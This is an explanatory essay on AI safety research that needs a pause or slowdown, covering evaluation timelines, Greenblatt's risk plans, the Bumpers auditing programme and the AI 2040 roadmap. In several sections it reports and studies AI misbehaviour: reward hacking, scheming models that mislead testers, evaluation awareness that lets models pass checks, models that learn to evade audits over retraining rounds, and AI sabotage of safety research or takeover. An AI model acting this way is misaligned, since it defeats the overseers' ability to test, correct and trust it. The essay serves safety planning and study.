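# Safety research that depends on a pause or slowdown in AI development

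## What research needs extra time, and who can grant it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Most of it happens alongside ordinary product work and doesn't require a delay. Some of it is useful only if a developer delays releasing a model, using it inside the company, or training a stronger one. People have called for such delays since at least 2023. Apart from whether a delay is wise or likely, these calls raise the practical question of what researchers would do with the extra time and whether they should prepare for it now.

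Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. Outside auditors ask for eight weeks to look for goals that the model may conceal. They need the time because they choose each test based on the results of earlier ones. But the developer plans to release the model in one week, so the auditors only have time to run the tests they prepared in advance and write up the results.

Real schedules look much like this. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists figures published by developers and evaluators, which miclchen gathered using an AI model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute had three working days with it and its American counterpart had one week. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received a first version twelve days before the launch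 and declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. The longest recent window on the list is the three weeks that METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent on OpenAI's GPT-5. Many developers publish no durations, so the list may not be typical, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also found that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is half of what the auditors in the example want.

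The seven weeks they lack would have to be *granted time*, the calendar time that a pause or slowdown adds to the schedule a developer would otherwise have kept. A *pause* is a period in which one or more developers stop a defined activity, such as training, internal use or release of stronger models. In a *slowdown*, development continues, but more slowly than it otherwise would. Public argument often confuses the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable and asks for a slowdown instead. But in the same essay he announces a six-week hold on Anthropic's next training run, which is a pause as defined here because one company has stopped one activity.

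Whether a developer can give the auditors their eight weeks depends mostly on its *lead time*, meaning how long it can wait before its closest competitor overtakes it. The seven weeks of waiting are also an *alignment tax*, the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building a system safely. As *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft safety plan for a leading developer, points out, competitors who are racing hard will not adopt a safe method if this tax is too high, even if the leader gives them the method. Given these pressures, a researcher may turn to *low-investment planning*, which means assuming the extra weeks will never come and picking only projects that would help at a company that spends little on safety and accepts no delay.

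### A test for pause-dependence

Projects need granted time to different degrees. Let V(0) be a project's value if the developer keeps to its normal schedule, and V(T) its value if the schedule grows by T weeks. Value here could be, for example, how much the project lowers the chance of a disaster. The project is *pause-dependent* for a given T when V(T) is much larger than V(0).

Judging whether V(T) is "much larger" than V(0) requires both the ratio V(T)/V(0) and the difference V(T) − V(0). The ratio measures how far the project depends on the extra time. But a project that is nearly worthless without the extra weeks and only slightly more valuable with them can have an enormous ratio, so anyone deciding whether the weeks are worth asking for should also look at the difference. The figures below are invented, on a scale of 0 to 100, and only their pattern matters.

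| Project | Normal schedule, V(0) | Eight more weeks, V(8) | Three more years, V(156) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitoring tool | 40 | 43 | 45 |
| Deep audit before use | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Long evaluation | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Multi-year theory programme | 2 | 2 | 30 |

The monitoring tool might be a small model that scans a larger model's actions and flags suspicious ones for a person to check. Engineers can build it on last year's models, switch it on the day the new model is released, and keep improving it afterwards. An extra eight weeks before release would prevent only a few false alarms.

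A *deep pre-deployment audit* is an open-ended investigation of a trained model's goals and behaviour, with access to its internals or training data, before the model is deployed. Its value on a normal schedule can be close to nothing. Apollo, for example, decided not to provide an assessment of Opus 4.6 because it had too little time to develop the experiments. The jump to 40 in the table is based on the assumption that auditors find more when they have more weeks, which experiments on audits can test.

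An *extended evaluation*, testing that runs longer or through more rounds of repair than a release schedule allows, benefits more steadily from extra time. Charnock and colleagues explain that a longer window lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one the model doesn't have. Longer tasks also take longer to test. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, complained in the summer of 2026 that METR could not measure how well models work on their own on tasks longer than about 13 hours.

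The theory programme might aim to explain why a given way of training produces a model with given goals, well enough to predict the result beforehand. Eight extra weeks would not help it, so for T = 8 it is no more pause-dependent than the monitoring tool, but for T = 156 it is the most dependent project in the table, judged by the ratio. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which favours an international halt, thinks that reaching the necessary understanding could take decades of dedicated research. Bumpers, a near-term plan published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, sets theory aside for much the same reason. Its premise is that nobody will soon understand the risk well enough to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed.

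A description of research that needs a pause should say how long the pause must be. Lists of what to do with slower development tend to leave this out. For example, a list by the Anthropic researcher Drake Thomas, which thezvi reproduces, includes both outside audits of individual incidents and a vastly better science of how AI behaviour develops. A few weeks could make a real difference to an audit but would hardly advance the science.

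### Why work may need granted time

Some work needs time because its steps must be done in order. An auditor notices something odd, forms a guess, designs an experiment, and learns from the result which experiment to run next. Nobody can retest a repair before making it. Suppose five of the auditors' eight weeks go to steps that must be done in order, and the other three to work that several teams could divide. With n teams the audit takes 5 + 3/n weeks. Three teams finish in six weeks, and a thousand teams still need slightly more than five, so no budget is large enough to fit the audit into one week. Better tools can shorten a step, and AI systems that write the auditors' code may shorten it a lot, but with any given set of tools there is a minimum time that hiring more people does not reduce.

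Other work needs a finished model that is not yet in use. If auditors start before the model is finished, the version they receive can differ meaningfully from the one the public gets, as miclchen notes. If they start after release, they may find a problem only after it has done damage. The model also has to be capable enough to be worth studying. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet deceive or manipulate to any significant degree. Amodei compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. With current models, Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

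A developer that holds back a finished model for an audit gives up revenue and part of its lead and, as Charnock and colleagues add, must spare employees to oversee the evaluators. The total cost may be very large, but a developer can choose to bear it, and a government could compensate the developer if it thought the audit was worth the money.

A race also ties up staff and computing that safety research could use. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that when Anthropic delayed its training run, it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others. A pause frees such people because their usual work stops, but a company could also hire more of them or reserve part of its computing for safety without pausing. Specialists are scarce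 and chips are expensive, but money can buy more computing and hire more people, so a researcher who lacks only computing should ask for a budget before asking for a pause.

Money can meet all of these needs except the need to do the steps in order. That is the best reason to think that some safety work depends on being granted time, even at a company that is generous with everything else.

### Who can grant it, and how much

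A single developer can grant anything from days to months of extra time. Outside evaluators have little say, because safety testing depends on companies choosing to work with them, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports. The developer's lead over its competitors limits how much time it can grant. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The roadmap summary assumes that the leading developer is one to twelve months ahead and willing to use most of that lead on a pause for safety work. It advises against using all of it, because the pause ends in a *handoff*, the point at which the developer lets AI systems run most of the work of building and aligning their successors,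 and those systems will need some lead left to proceed carefully.

A government can hold back every developer in its territory at once, so no company loses ground to a domestic competitor by waiting. This makes delays of months or years possible. Amodei proposes a short one, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build later ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further. Its options include a temporary ban on improving frontier models and a rule that only models trained at least nine months ago may do AI research. Foreign competitors still limit how long a country can wait, but the limit may be looser than the six to twelve months suggest. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to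 steal. How much is hard to say, and the argument is weaker the more of China's progress is its own. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

Gaining years of extra time would require an agreement between states. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, describes a verified deal between the United States and China under which superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. MIRI's proposed halt would last until the field is justifiably confident that it can continue safely. Such arrangements may not hold for that long. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, Kokotajlo's group expects a complete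 pause to collapse within a few years or decades, and thinks it could not stop every secret project in the meantime.

The four projects therefore depend on very different people for extra time. A single company's management could give the auditors their eight weeks immediately. The theory programme needs something close to a treaty, but it can start without one because it does not have to wait for any particular model.

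### Delaying release, internal use or training

Two delays of the same length can permit quite different research, depending on which activity stops.

If a developer delays the *release* of a finished model, auditors can investigate it, evaluators can run long tests, and engineers can fix the problems found and test again, all before the public has the model. One example is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is listed in the timeline of KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. During such a delay, however, staff may keep using the model inside the company, and work on its successor may continue. Internal use carries its own risks, which release testing does not cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a separate month-long exercise on AI agents working inside Anthropic,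 Google, Meta and OpenAI.

A delay in *internal use* keeps the model away from some or all of the company's own work. Anthropic is trying a narrow version. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances its capabilities, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work may begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. This gives auditors a chance to catch a model with bad aims before it has helped to build the next one, which a delay in release alone does not. A delay in internal use need not delay release to customers. Under the nine-month rule, the public would probably have each model before the developer could use it for AI research, whereas a delay in release alone lets the developer use the model first.

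When a developer delays *training*, there is no new model to examine, but the delay frees staff and computing and leaves more time to get theory, security and better tests ready. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei would use a slower pace partly to improve monitoring, sandboxing and training environments, all of which engineers can do with existing models. Outsiders will find this kind of delay the hardest to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's announcement, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one.

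The terms of a pause can also deprive safety researchers of the computing they need. The simplest government pause in the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use their computing only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. This would stop frontier training and be fairly easy to enforce, but safety researchers would have more time and no computing for experiments. The group would like to reserve some computing for safety research, but expects this to make enforcement harder because inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

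## The case for planning as if no extra time will come

A researcher choosing a project today has to guess whether any of these delays will happen. People who favour low-investment planning think the guess hardly matters, because the low-investment project is usually the better choice either way. In the invented figures above, the monitoring tool beats the deep audit both on a normal schedule and with eight extra weeks, so someone who could work on only one should choose the tool.

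Real projects may not follow that pattern, but there are reasons to think many do. Most developers will probably be in a hurry when AI systems first become dangerous, and a hurried developer will adopt only methods that are ready and take little effort to use. The danger is also greatest if nobody waits, so good research can reduce risk the most in that case. With so few people working on safety, it seems wasteful to assign some of them to projects that may never get the time they need.

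### How likely is a delay?

Developers' promises to stop have not lasted well. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training once a model passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It added that American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends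 for the whole industry.

The same announcement gives a good example of research failing to keep up with AI development. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models add to biological risk. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Someone who expects no delay might conclude that these studies are a poor use of money, though one could equally conclude that a delay should be used for this kind of work.

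*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts reviewing the safety field's strategy, judges that a voluntary commitment by a single company is unlikely to hold. Other developers' policies were mostly looser than Anthropic's to begin with, and many never mentioned withdrawing a model from use. There may also be little time left to negotiate anything better. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Even the alignment roadmap, which is a plan for using a pause, warns that something "much less reasonable" will probably happen instead.

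Most of this evidence concerns binding promises and long delays, and it is less informative about short delays. Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026 and announced a six-week hold on a training run later that year, so a company that refuses to promise a pause may still take one. One could reasonably expect no treaty and still give a delay of a few weeks a decent chance.

### What a hurried company accepts

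In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) describes the sort of company that low-investment planners have in mind. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which develops AI control: safeguards that should prevent serious harm even if the model has bad aims. In the scenario, ten employees worry about catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, while the rest of the company talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously. The ten are fairly free to do as they like, as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them.

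Shlegeris imagines them with only about 3% of the company's computing power. They also have little political capital, so if a safety measure makes a colleague's work harder, the company will remove it. They can use complicated methods as long as only their own team has to deal with the complications.

An eight-week audit might fit within the computing budget, but it would delay the release that everyone else is working towards, which is about the largest burden a safety team could place on its colleagues. A monitoring tool that checks records of the model's actions afterwards would burden them much less. The ten could probably keep that tool, but they would have no hope of getting the audit.

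Several people who replied to the post thought even these assumptions were too generous. One calculated that ten people among roughly a thousand researchers is 1%, then lowered the figure to perhaps 0.3% because the company would value the team's work less than other research. This commenter still thought 0.3% was enough for useful safety work. Their more serious objection was that almost anything useful would affect everybody else's work. They saw monitoring after the fact as the main exception, but thought even that would cause some trouble.

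If the critics are right, fewer projects pass the test of being cheap and causing little inconvenience, and the comparison with pause-dependent work is also closer. The monitoring tool's 40 points depend on someone switching it on. If the ten employees can't make that happen, the tool's value without a delay could be nearer to the audit's 5.

Outside testers already work under similar limits. Axios reports that they often share a single connection to a model and reach its usage cap before they can run a large evaluation. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers must stay on the companies' good side. That will make it hard for them to ask for eight weeks.

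### Five plans for different amounts of political will

Shlegeris worked out many of these ideas with Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague at Redwood. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks four plans and a worst case, E, by how much political will each requires.

| Plan | Political will | Time or resources for safety | What the work aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Extensive safety research and a slow, controlled rise in AI abilities |
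| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | A leading company will spend its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | A fast and possibly rough handoff to AI systems |
| D | Very little beyond a small team in the company | A limited share of computing | Getting research out of AI systems and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Practically none | Almost no dedicated effort | Creating more political will |

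Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. By these figures, moving from Plan E to Plan A would remove 68 percentage points of risk, far more than a monitoring tool is expected to. Yet Greenblatt advises people to focus on Plans C and D, and stresses the role company staff and leaders can play.

The advice depends on both how likely and how dangerous each plan is. Research that helps only under Plan A can remove at most the 7 points of risk that remain there, and only if Plan A happens. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 10% chance. Perfect research for it would lower the overall risk by 0.7 points, while research that removed 5 points under a plan with a 40% chance would lower it by 2 points. Under Plan E there is plenty of risk to remove, but hardly anyone could apply the research, so the useful work there is political.

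One difficulty with this reasoning is that the 7% already assumes ten years of extensive safety work. If researchers reached Plan A with no idea how to use the decade, the risk would be higher, and research done beforehand could remove more of it. This may not matter much under Plan A, because ten years is long enough to develop an agenda from scratch. It matters more under Plan C, where a month spent on hiring and arranging access could take up half the available time. The percentages are also one person's judgement, so they are more useful for ranking the plans than for precise calculation.

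The advice to focus on Plans C and D only partly supports low-investment planning, though people sometimes cite it as full support. The two to nine months in Plan C are granted time, because a leader who was simply racing would not spend them on safety. The auditors' eight weeks would fit into two months, though they would take up nearly all of it, while a theory programme that needs decades would not fit into nine. So a researcher who follows Greenblatt has a reason to neglect the theory programme, but should still work on the audit. Plan D is the only one of the two in which the choice depends mainly on what a hurried company will tolerate.

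Plan C also has a counterpart in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation is dramatically speeding up AI research. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

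These conditions may seldom hold. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so. Still, a written policy at a leading developer is enough to make Plan C worth preparing for.

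Greenblatt also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which governments carry out a version of Plan A. The group presents the scenario as what governments should do and says explicitly that it is not a prediction, so wanting a ten-year slowdown is consistent with advising most researchers to prepare for a few months.

### Catching mistakes without deep understanding

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* outlines a possible research programme that does not depend on a breakthrough. The developer fine-tunes a model as usual and audits it at several points, using many different methods. If an audit turns up a warning sign, researchers look for the cause in the training data or logs, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, and try again with a change that addresses the cause. If monitoring turns up a warning sign once the model is in use, the developer can repeat the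 process.

Some safety problems can be addressed on a normal development schedule. When Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning the model earned a good score without doing what the task was for. Engineers reduced the problem by adjusting their standard fine-tuning methods, and didn't need a general theory of why reward hacking happens.

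The proposal relies on having about half a dozen largely independent methods, so that a model of roughly human ability could not evade all of them. One obstacle for such a model is distinguishing real opportunities to cause harm from artificial tests, but this is probably getting easier. Chan told Axios that models were starting to learn when someone was evaluating them. This *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be under test, could weaken several methods at once, since a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may pass every behavioural check.

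Repeating the cycle creates a further problem, which *Putting up Bumpers* openly discusses. Each round rejects models that the audits catch, so a model that finally passes may simply be one that the audits can't catch. Let f be the chance that a round of retraining really fixes the problem, and m the chance that the audits miss a problem that is still there. Assume that a good model always passes and that the rounds are independent. The chance that the first model to pass is still misaligned is then

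(1 − f)m / [f + (1 − f)m].

If half of all attempts succeed and the audits miss 5% of bad models, the model that finally passes has about a 5% chance of being bad, and the developer will need two rounds on average. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, the chance rises to about 49%, after roughly ten rounds. Audits that missed only one bad model in a thousand would cut that 49% to about 2%. A long run of failures is therefore a bad sign even when the last test goes well, because it suggests that few attempts succeed. If later attempts learn to avoid the audits, the miss rate rises with each round and the real risk is higher than these figures.

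A developer can build better audits in advance, and they would help a great deal, but the rounds themselves take time. The essay accepts that adequate alignment might be enormously slow and expensive, with each repair throwing away much of a costly training run. It concludes that the plan would then work only if competitors and regulators allowed developers as long as they needed. A developer can follow the proposal on an ordinary schedule unless the audits find a problem that is very hard to fix. The programme would then depend on a pause, just when the developer most needs it to work.

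### What if one of the conditions fails?

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens objects to plans in which every step has to succeed. If the first step works only under condition A, the second under B and the third under C, the plan fails when any condition is false.

Dickens's example is Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2025), which Dickens considered the best from any leading developer at the time. Dickens lists eight conditions the plan depends on and thinks there are many more. AI abilities must not jump unexpectedly, and tests must be able to reveal dangerous abilities. The company must devote enough computing to alignment even when other uses would be more profitable. There must also be enough time to work out countermeasures after stronger abilities appear, so even a mainstream company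 plan may implicitly rely on time that a race would not allow. If each of the eight conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%.

Dickens would prefer a set of actions that rely on different conditions, so that some can still work if the conditions for others fail. Google's plan has some of this breadth, since it tries both to give the model good aims and to limit the damage if that fails. Dickens thinks the broadest published plan is Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers four possible futures and how each could end well. Barnett and Scher prefer the one in which countries build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work and may eventually halt it. Dickens thinks this route depends on the fewest conditions, but also notes that the number of conditions matters less than the probability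 that they all hold. A single demanding condition, such as agreement among rival states, can be less likely than several easy ones together.

This argument weakens the case for low-investment planning less than it may seem to at first, because low-investment research still works if a developer grants more time. But a portfolio made up only of such research could fail if its methods aren't good enough. If a model can hide its aims from every quick test, monitoring may fail whether or not the developer is in a hurry, and a field that has studied only low-investment methods will have no others to try.

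Choosing projects only because they take little work also wastes a delay if one comes. Suppose a developer unexpectedly offers eight weeks. Researchers who have only the monitoring tool can raise its value from 40 to 43. The audit could have added 35 points in the same time, but nobody has designed it. The field's strategy has had a similar problem before. According to *Have we already lost?*, many people planned in 2024 to buy time, use it to get research out of AI systems, and turn that research into technical and political solutions. The last step received the least effort, and many hoped to improvise it. A commenter on *AI 2040* makes a similar point about politics, arguing that the will to slow AI down might appear very suddenly and would do little good unless someone already had a plan worth carrying out.

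### The limits of a small field

There are too few safety researchers to prepare for every possible future. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work. If the technical researchers divided themselves equally among twelve possible futures, each future would get 50 people, even those that almost nobody expects. Some projects would then be too small to succeed even if the futures they were meant for came about.

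The record of ambitious research gives this reply some support. *Have we already lost?* lists several programmes that aimed to solve large parts of the alignment problem rigorously, including attempts to understand in detail how models work internally, and finds that none has been a massive success. That is a good reason to choose more modest work for the next two years. It is weaker evidence against programmes meant to take decades, since their supporters would not have expected a large result by 2026.

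The field is also less fixed in size than the reply assumes. The number of technical researchers doubled from about 300 in 2022, and research fellowship programs expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone. New graduates cannot replace experienced auditors straight away, but as the obvious projects that need few resources become fully staffed, another person on monitoring adds less than the first few did. At some point the next researcher would do more good on an audit that has only a moderate chance of running. Where that point lies depends on the odds of a delay and the resources needed to prepare for it.

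Dickens does not ask for a plan for every possible future. The first few branches matter most because they cover most of the probability. For a small field, one branch might be a company that does not wait at all, and another a company that uses two months of its lead. Preparing for these two involves much of the same work. The Bumpers programme needs people who can examine a model's internals and trace bad behaviour back to its training data, and a deep audit needs the same people and many of the same tools. The theory programme shares much less with either, so preparing for a pause of many years takes more researchers away from work that a hurried company could use.

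## The case for preparing research before a pause

Someone who expects most developers to hurry can still think a delay of a few weeks is fairly likely. If one comes, it may be short and start with little warning. Research takes time to set up, since somebody has to find the people, arrange access to the model and choose the experiments. In some pauses, the date when development can resume depends on the results of the research, so a slow start makes the pause longer. People who accept these claims conclude that researchers should design the work before the pause begins.

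The proposal is to prepare a *ready-to-execute agenda*, a research plan whose questions, staff, access, computing and decision rules are in place before anyone grants a pause. The main aim is to reduce *set-up time*, the part of a pause spent arranging people, access and tools before research begins.

### What a slow start costs

In the audit example, n teams need 5 + 3/n weeks. Suppose the auditors have eight weeks in all. If everything is ready on the first day, one team can finish. With one week of set-up, the audit needs two teams, and with two weeks of set-up, it needs three. After three weeks of set-up, only five weeks remain, and no number of teams can finish in time.

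Capable AI systems will probably shorten some of the set-up, because they can write test code quickly. They will help less when a company's lawyers have to agree on what outsiders may see, or when managers have to decide which result would stop a release. Companies can settle some of these questions long before any pause. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The main purpose is to let outsiders verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, but evaluators who already have access also wouldn't have to spend the start of a pause negotiating for it.

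How much preparation helps also depends on how AI development goes. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* considers a path on which very capable AI arrives while the world's main institutions are much the same as today. On this path, preparing to automate safety research seems especially important, while preparing for a coordinated slowdown "may also be worth a shot". This is fairly mild support for planning a pause, but the two kinds of preparation overlap if AI systems would do most of the research during a pause.

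### A plan for using a few months

The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* is a plan for a pause of this kind. Greenblatt and a co-author call it a very rough draft and ask readers to treat it as internal research notes. They wrote it for the leading company in Plan C, which they assume has a lead of one to twelve months. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company spends most of that lead on safety, because the lead is so short.

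The plan has four phases.

| Phase | When it starts | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already started | Develop methods while models are too weak to pose a major danger themselves |
| Mitigation | AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job | Guard against dangerous models while getting safety research out of them |
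| Pause | AI systems are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research | Use most of the lead to make these systems trustworthy and good at safety work |
| Handoff | The company judges that it can rely on the systems | AI systems manage the building and aligning of their successors, with some lead left |

*Scheming* becomes a serious concern in the mitigation phase. A scheming model has aims its developers would reject, and it deliberately misleads its testers to hide them. The preparation phase may not last much longer. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation.

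For the first two phases, the roadmap divides safety research into six areas: safeguarding against misbehaving models, studying models that resemble schemers, getting good safety work out of AI systems, finding ways to gain more time, measuring capabilities, and a mixed group that includes interpretability and honesty. Much of this work consists of building tests, which Greenblatt and the co-author think could be most of the difficulty.

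Scheming is hard to test for because a real schemer would try to avoid being studied, but researchers can build stand-ins. They might set up training so that scheming is more likely to arise by itself, or directly train a model to behave as a schemer would. They can also study a model that resembles a schemer in only one respect. One such model expressed conservative political views only when it was confident that it was talking to a conservative, much as a schemer might behave badly only when it was confident that nobody was testing it. The roadmap's rough guess is that half the value of this research would come from models in which scheming arises by itself, a third from models that resemble a schemer in only one respect, and a sixth from models trained to imitate scheming.

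Researchers who start working with stand-ins for the real model only when the pause begins will have trouble interpreting their results. Even if a repair works on every stand-in, they need some reason to believe it will work on the real model. Experience with many kinds of stand-in would help them judge this, but it takes a long time to acquire.

A company planning a handoff also needs tests of whether AI systems do good work on problems whose answers are hard to check. The roadmap suggests asking them to rediscover results that safety researchers have not published, or giving them only the knowledge available in 2005 and seeing whether their ideas about AI strategy make sense in hindsight. It also suggests having them design a rocket without test flights and then checking whether it works.

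Some of these tests depend on decisions that developers and researchers must make well in advance. An unpublished result is useful only if the people who found it keep it out of the training data. Developers also need to keep some tests out of training entirely, so they can tell whether a model has learned to do the work properly or only to pass the tests. A company that has trained on all its tests by the time it pauses will have to spend part of the pause making new ones.

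Trying these methods before a pause would also reveal some of their faults. Researchers might learn that a test gives no useful feedback, or that each round of repair takes too long for the months available, and still have time to look for another method. Preparation helps less if a method works on present models but fails on stronger ones without anyone noticing, and a team that has used the method for two years may even trust it too much.

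### When is a pause worth most?

A single company can use its lead only once, so the timing of its pause matters. The roadmap's default is to wait until AI systems are capable enough to do the safety research, because researchers can then study the systems they are worried about and get more work done per month.

In one of Greenblatt's estimates, AI that speeds up AI research labour by a factor of s speeds up safety research labour by about s^0.6. The gain is smaller for safety because the results are harder to check. When AI research labour is three times as productive, safety labour is about 1.9 times as productive, and a six-month pause provides nearly twelve ordinary months of safety labour. When the factor for AI research is fifteen, the factor for safety is about 5.1, and the same pause provides about thirty months. Progress would increase by less than this, because some experiments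 will still take as long as before and researchers also need computing power and good judgement.

By the same numbers, a week of set-up delay means losing more work in a late pause, equal to about two weeks of ordinary labour at the lower speed and five at the higher one. But the AI systems would also be better at helping with the set-up, so the value of preparation for a late pause depends on how much of the delay comes from things they can't do.

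Under the roadmap, a company would not normally continue past this point without a handoff. Even if safeguards could contain more capable systems, people would have to hold back the systems' research until they understood it well enough to know it was right. At that stage, human understanding would limit progress, so smarter AI systems would not help much.

Waiting also carries a risk, since the company has to build and use increasingly dangerous models before it stops. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% after an early pause and 30% after a late one, with a chance r of disaster before the late pause begins. The total risk of waiting is r + (1 − r) × 0.30, which is below 40% only if r is less than about 14%. These numbers are invented, but the roadmap's case for waiting has the same structure. It assumes that safeguards keep the risk before the pause fairly low and that months at the later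 stage reduce risk by much more than earlier months do. If the AI systems secretly sabotage the safety research, the second assumption is false even if they produce a huge amount of work.

Greenblatt and a co-author recommend stopping earlier in some cases, such as when safeguards no longer work or the company has an unusually large lead. Poor security can also be a reason to stop earlier, because competitors who depend on the company's leaked models and methods would slow down too.

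A plan to pause later may be harder to carry out than it sounds. The company has to notice when its systems reach the threshold for pausing, then stop just as they become most useful. Greenblatt and the co-author expect that in practice companies will go past the threshold, and that AI systems will gain control because people can no longer keep up, without anyone deciding to hand it over. A company preparing for a late pause should therefore also develop ways to measure when its systems have reached the threshold.

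In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, defends the opposite timing. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Neither the US government nor any American company has a lead that long, so on this view a few months are best used to seek an agreement that provides more time.

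The disagreement is partly about whether the time available for a pause is fixed. If it is, an early pause uses up months that would be more useful later. If stopping early leads to a treaty, a few months could turn into years. But negotiations might fail, and then the United States would have given up part of its lead before AI could help much with the research. Lifland's fallback is to resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

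A pause can also come too early for research, as Amodei thinks one in 2023 would have. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), adds that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress. For example, researchers could study a model's written reasoning for signs of bad aims only once they had models that reasoned in writing. Yet Pachocki also thinks no company's alignment and monitoring are good enough to justify continuing at full speed for much longer.

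A company with a short lead seems better off delaying its pause, as long as its safeguards hold and it can tell when to stop. A government that can make all its companies pause has less reason to delay. The timing also affects what to prepare. An early pause needs a research agenda for the models that exist now, while much of the preparation for a late pause is making AI systems better at safety research and learning how to check their work.

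### Preparing for a slowdown of ten years

In Plan A, the main scenario in *AI 2040*, a deal between the United States and China allows far more time by delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the scenario when the AI Futures Project released it on 9 July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox describe the delay as a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the power that the technology brings and keep the process reversible.

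Much of the hope for alignment in Plan A comes from giving many people years of access to AI systems of roughly human ability. Researchers would have time to work out their agenda after the slowdown began, so preparing that agenda now is less urgent than preparing whatever makes the slowdown possible and keeps it from collapsing.

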